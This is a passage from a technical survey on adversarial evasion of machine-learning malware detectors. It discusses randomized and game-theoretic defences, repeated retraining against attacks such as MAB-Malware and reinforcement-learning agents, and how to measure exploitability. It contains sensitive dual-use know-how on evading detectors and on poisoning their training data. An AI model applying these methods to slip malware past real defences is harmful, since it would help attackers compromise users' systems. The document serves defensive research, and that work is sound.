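The owner could also run both detectors and flag a file when either one does. Edit A would then evade at most 10% of the time and edit B at most 20%, far less than 43%. But this would raise more false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of benign files, the two together could flag up to 2%, while the mixture would still flag 1%. For a fair comparison, the owner would need to raise both thresholds until the combined detector also flagged 1%, then measure evasion again.

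Feige and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a good combination exists. The second part of their paper allows the classifier to be any function of the input. This game can be drawn as a two-sided graph, with a line between a malicious file and a benign file whenever the opponent can make them look the same. Any classifier must make errors on at least one end of each line. The best classifier makes its errors on a set of files that touches every line and has the lowest total probability. In a two-sided graph, this set never needs to include a fraction of a file, so a fixed classifier does as well as any random one. Randomizing can therefore help only when the owner is limited to certain detectors. Owners are limited in practice because nobody can compute the ideal classifier over all possible programs.

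Most proposed randomized malware detectors do not derive their probabilities from a game. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2017), randomly delete some of a file's features before passing the rest to the network. The evader cannot know which of its added features will remain, but it can add more than it needs. If the detector deletes each feature with probability one half, it will delete all of ten added features only about once in a thousand scans. In 2018, after breaking several randomized defences for image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner raised the more general objection that an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws and so attack the whole distribution at once.

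Rashid and Such applied this criticism to malware in 2023, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They attacked several Android and Windows defences that switch between models or configurations. Edits transferred from other models achieved high evasion rates, as did attacks that used repeated queries. They also showed that an attacker can use queries to infer how such a defence is configured, which would help the attacker estimate the odds of each model being used or recognize which one produced a response.

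## Repeated attack and retraining on real programs

Instead of using a feature-space model, a detector's owner can retrain repeatedly against an attack that edits actual malware, as Tong and colleagues did with EvadeML. Every training vector then comes from a file that the evader can produce, but the owner still has to decide when to stop retraining.

### Three malware families

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, by Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, tests this procedure on Windows malware. The detector uses the EMBER features and is a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data. The evader is MAB-Malware, the bandit search described earlier. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat, with 250 malicious and 250 benign files per family. They chose these families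 because MAB-Malware had produced evading versions of 93% of the Mokes files, 73% of the Strab files and 98% of the DCRat files in a larger collection.

*Equilibria in Malware Detection Games When Evaders Make Discrete Edits* compares a detector with no hardening, a detector retrained once on edited files, and a detector retrained repeatedly. For the last, MAB-Malware edits the original training malware in each round to evade the latest detector. The detector then retrains on the original data and the evading files from all rounds so far. The process ends when the attack produces no new evading files. Finally, MAB-Malware attacks each detector with test files that were not used in training.

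| Family | Hardening | Evasion rate | Average queries per evasion | Accuracy on unedited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | None | 95.83% | 15.93 | 100% |
| Mokes | One round | 6.25% | 932.33 | 100% |
| Mokes | Repeated | 0% | none succeeded | 100% |
| Strab | None | 77.36% | 31.17 | 90% |
| Strab | One round | 45.28% | 79.71 | 92% |
| Strab | Repeated | 1.89% | 3,118 | 98% |
| DCRat | None | 96.00% | 16.44 | 98% |
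| DCRat | One round | 90.00% | 60.13 | 99% |
| DCRat | Repeated | 0% | none succeeded | 100% |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped for DCRat. Repeated retraining stopped nearly every attack without reducing accuracy on unedited files. For Strab, that accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, perhaps because the edited files enlarged a small training set.

The test sets are very small. The reported rates fit sets of 100 files, of which 48 are malicious for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat. Strab's 1.89% is therefore one file, and the hundredfold increase in queries also comes from one file. At 95% confidence, zero evasions in 48 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% for the same attack on new Mokes files. For Strab the limit is about 9%. With roughly 50 benign files per test set, the experiment also can't distinguish a detector that flags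 1% of benign programs from one that flags none.

Jurečková and colleagues report how many new evading files the attack produced from the training malware, but they don't give an evasion rate for each round.

| Round | Mokes | Strab | DCRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 128 | 155 |
| 2 | 139 | 118 | 155 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 155 |
| 4 | 4 | 99 | |
| 5 | | 1 | |

The attack on DCRat produced a full batch of 155 evading files three times, and then the count dropped sharply. For Strab, the count fell to 25 and then rose to 99. If the detector's owner had decided that 25 was low enough, retrained once more and stopped, the next attack would have gotten 99 files past the deployed detector.

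### Does the process reach an equilibrium?

Jurečková and colleagues conclude that all three families reached an approximate (ε-Nash) equilibrium. They report zero exploitability for Mokes and DCRat.

They set out to solve a Stackelberg problem, and a single classifier that solves one need not be part of a Nash equilibrium, as the monotone detector showed. The two solutions agree if no edit evades the detector and it classifies every unedited file correctly, because neither player can then gain by changing strategy. The final Mokes and DCRat detectors made no errors on the test files, so for these two families the claim depends on whether MAB-Malware would have found a working edit if one existed.

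MAB-Malware may miss evasions because it uses one search method with one set of edits, and its bandit model ignores interactions between edits. The earlier guarantee for retraining until the evader finds nothing new requires an exact search. Jurečková and colleagues also describe Strab's final evasion rate as the limit of what a random forest can achieve with these features, but they tried no other attack or training method that could establish this.

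Their test for convergence also has a weakness. They say the process has converged when further retraining no longer reduces the evasion rate by much. By that rule, the DCRat detector would have converged in the second round, when the attack was producing as many evading files as in the first. Waiting until the attack produces no new evading files avoids this mistake, but it is only as reliable as the attack's ability to find them.

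The process resembles *fictitious play*, in which each player best-responds each round to the average of the opponent's past play. Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite zero-sum games the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. The detector trains on all past edited files, much as in fictitious play, but Robinson's theorem doesn't cover this process because the evader responds only to the latest detector, as in iterated best response, and the owner deploys the last detector instead of drawing at random from all of them.

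The earlier two-by-two game shows what can go wrong. Edit A evades detector 1 with probability 0.9 and detector 2 with probability 0.1, while edit B evades them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the detector best-responds to all past edits and the evader best-responds to the latest detector.

- The evader makes edit A whenever detector 1 is active and edit B whenever detector 2 is.
- The owner chooses detector 1 only when A makes up less than a third of the past edits.
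- The share of A therefore settles at one third, and so does the share of rounds in which the owner uses detector 1.

The process never stops switching, so an owner who deploys the latest detector faces an evasion rate of 0.9 or 0.6, depending on when the process is halted. Drawing at random from all past detectors would limit the evasion rate to 0.467, still above the equilibrium value of 0.433. In fictitious play, the share of detector 1 would approach 5/12 and the evasion rate would approach 0.433.

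The owner in this example has only two classifiers to choose from. An owner who retrains a random forest has many more, and if one of them catches every edit the evader can find, the alternation can end by itself, as it did for Mokes.

### Hardening a commercial antivirus model

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (*How to Train your Antivirus*, 2024) hardened a neural network that forms part of a widely used antivirus product. The network reads a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in a sandbox. The report lists 13 categories of items that the program used, including files, registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database), commands and API calls. The data came from 26,200 programs, and the malware among them came from three families.

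The evader is a reinforcement learning agent. At each step it chooses what kind of change to make, which category to change and how to generate the new text. It may add entries to any category and replace entries in any except API calls, where a replacement could break the program, but it may not remove entries. If it renames a file, the new name replaces the old one throughout the report, so the report still describes a consistent run. The agent may make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes, although an average report has only about 1,000 entries.

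In each of 15 rounds, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues train a new agent from scratch and then retrain the detector on original and edited reports. The old agent often fails against the retrained detector, so reusing it would make the detector look more robust than it is. After the last round, they train one more agent, for longer, on held-out reports. They also compare the result with that of training on gradient-based changes to the network's input. The table gives the final evasion rates in per cent.

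| Detector's task | Hardening | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unedited reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | None | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Malicious or benign | Gradient-based | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
| Malicious or benign | Repeated attack | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |
| Malware family | None | 100 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
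| Malware family | Repeated attack | 0.0 | 0.5 | 98.8 |

Before hardening, the agent often needed as few as 10 changes. Gradient-based training barely helped, consistent with the poor transfer Dyrmishi and colleagues found for Windows malware. Hardening also changed the evidence the detectors relied on. The network that separates malware from benign programs initially gave disproportionate weight to file names, which the agent can replace, but this weight fell as training went on. In the network that identifies families, the most important evidence became API calls, the only entries the agent can't replace.

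The agent edits reports rather than the programs themselves. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that running every edited program in the sandbox would take about seven years for an average training session, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. To check that the edits are feasible, they modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the same changes while a program runs, and inspected a handful of cases by hand. The method is therefore still a feature-space model, though a carefully restricted one. It excludes an evader who can remove report entries by rewriting the source code.

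They also prove that if the agent receives a reward of 1 for evading the detector and 0 otherwise, the detector is robust with probability p exactly when the best possible agent's expected reward is 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the expected reward is the probability of evasion. The theorem provides a guarantee only if the trained agent is the best possible one, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure. The final evasion rate of 1.6% therefore shows only that p is at most 98.4% on the test reports.

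### Alternating with one detector or weighting several

Ebrahimi, Li and colleagues (2022) also alternate between strengthening a learned attack and retraining the detector in *An Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*. Using 33.2 gigabytes of working malware, they improved the robustness of three detectors: LGBM, which uses boosted trees, by a factor of 4, MalConv by a factor of 7, and NonNeg, which has non-negative weights, by a factor of 11. They acknowledge that the method is suboptimal. We can infer little from these factors about how far the detectors are from equilibrium, because a large improvement can still leave a low detection rate. If robustness means the share of edited files detected, NonNeg can't have caught more than one in eleven before retraining, and a rise from 2% to 22% would be an elevenfold improvement.

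*REPLICANT*, by McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, applies the alternating approach to Android. In each of 15 rounds, a new agent with full access to the detector learns which fragments of code from benign apps to add to malicious ones. The researchers keep every evading version the agent finds during training, so the detector trains on many versions of each malicious app. The resulting detectors held the evasion rate below 17%, both for this attack and for APG, a greedy search from Pierazzi and colleagues' line of work.

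All of these systems end with one detector, and none computes a mixed strategy. *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to computing one with NashAE, which detects malware from its encrypted network traffic. The detector chooses weights for several classifiers, including a decision tree and a small neural network, and the evader chooses weights for several attacks. Each player adjusts its weights by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try.

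Weights over classifiers are a mixed strategy only if the detector uses them as probabilities for picking one classifier at random. NashAE appears to use them to combine the classifiers' outputs into one decision, which produces another fixed detector. If an edit evades two of three equally weighted classifiers, a majority vote misses it every time, while picking one classifier at random catches it a third of the time. Zhuang and colleagues describe the process as fictitious play, but their algorithm updates each player's weights in turn, and they offer no proof that it converges.

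Their experiment does show how much an adaptive evader can gain. In one collection, a rival ensemble called Omni detected over 80% of malicious traffic when the attacks came in fixed, equal proportions. When the evader could adjust the proportions, Omni detected only 22%, while NashAE detected about 80%. The attacks change traffic features within limits meant to keep the traffic valid, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic attack would change the traffic itself.

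### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Let J(θ, a) be the detector's loss when it uses parameters θ and the evader uses attack a. In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a final pair (θ̂, â) is

max over all a of J(θ̂, a) − min over all θ of J(θ, â).

An experiment can try only some attacks and detectors, so it may miss the attack that causes the highest loss and the detector that has the lowest. The difference it measures is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from chance variation in the test files. To get an upper bound, the owner needs an exact search or a proof, such as those that *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives for monotone models.

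If the owner tests the final detector only with the attack used in training, the evader's measured gain is zero by construction. Testing with an attack that training never used is more informative. McFadden and colleagues found that a detector hardened against APG was over five times as vulnerable to their own agent as one hardened against that agent. They also compared attacks on unhardened detectors, giving every attack the same code fragments and at most 20 queries per app. Against random forests, APG succeeded 65.8% of the time and their agent 93.3%. Against the DRMD detector, the rates were 25.2% and 90.2%, so an owner who tested only with APG would have underestimated the evasion rate by 65 percentage points.

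That comparison also matters for the Mokes, Strab and DCRat results, because it gives a reason to doubt that MAB-Malware finds the best response. McFadden and colleagues adapted five earlier learned attacks to Android, including MAB-Malware's bandit search, and their own agent beat each by at least 5.6 points on average. The ranking could differ on Windows.

The owner of a hardened detector could also test it on published adversarial files, which is faster than running new attacks. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used several attack programs to edit malware from RawMal-TF, which also supplied the three families. They released 44,347 edited files with family labels, 98.35% of which evade a classifier trained on EMBER. Scanning these files would take minutes, after removing any that derive from the detector's training malware. But the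 attacks targeted a different classifier, so a low evasion rate would be weak evidence that the detector resists attacks aimed at it. Testing attacks separately can also miss weaknesses to combined attacks. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), Li and Li found that their hardened ensemble resisted a broad range of attacks but not mixtures of them.

A longer search can find evasions that a shorter one misses. The one Strab file that evaded the final detector took 3,118 queries, so a search limited to 3,000 would have found no evasions. McFadden and colleagues found the same problem during training. With a fixed budget, the number of new evading apps collapsed after five rounds, which could easily have been mistaken for convergence. When they doubled the agent's training every five rounds, it kept finding new evading apps through all 15 rounds.

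A detector at equilibrium for the edits in the game model may still fail when tested against a larger edit set. Such a failure means the model was incomplete, even if training worked perfectly. The owner needs to know about this kind of failure as well as failures of training. In *REPLICANT*, the protection from training shrank as the evader gained code fragments that the defender had not used. An evader may also interfere with retraining. Košťál and Jureček showed that when edited malware labeled benign made up only 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. An owner who collects edited files from customers instead of generating them has to make sure the labels are correct.

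*Cross-play* means testing each detector against every attack, including those built for other detectors. Zhuang and colleagues did this for nine detectors, but not for NashAE. The table shows some of their evasion rates, in per cent, on one traffic collection. Bagging averages many models trained on random samples of the data, and BayesAE is NashAE without the adaptive evader.

| Detector under attack | Attack built for this detector | Strongest attack built for another detector |
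|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 40 | 96 |
| Decision tree | 62 | 96 |
| Bagging | 50 | 74 |
| BayesAE | 58 | 82 |

For each of these detectors, a better attack was available than the one built for it. Against the support vector machine, the evader gains 56 points by switching to the attack built for the neural network. In an earlier study of malware traffic, *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo and Morla (2020) also tested different attacks against hardened detectors. Their strongest attack could change every feature, which no evader could do under their assumptions, and they found that training on it did not generally produce the most robust detectors.

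Repeated retraining needs the same kind of table, with one detector and one attack from each round. Suppose three rounds give these evasion rates.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack built for detector 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Attack built for detector 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attack built for detector 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An owner who tests each detector only against its own attack sees the evasion rate fall from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.2. But the oldest attack evades detector 3 with probability 0.3, so the exploitability of the final detector-attack pair is at least 0.1. The owner can do better by using detector 3 with probability 0.8 and detector 2 with probability 0.2. This limits the evasion rate of all three attacks to at most 0.26, if the evader can't see which detector was drawn and can't retry. The owner would then train a new attack against this mixture,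 as in the double oracle algorithm, to check whether a better response exists.
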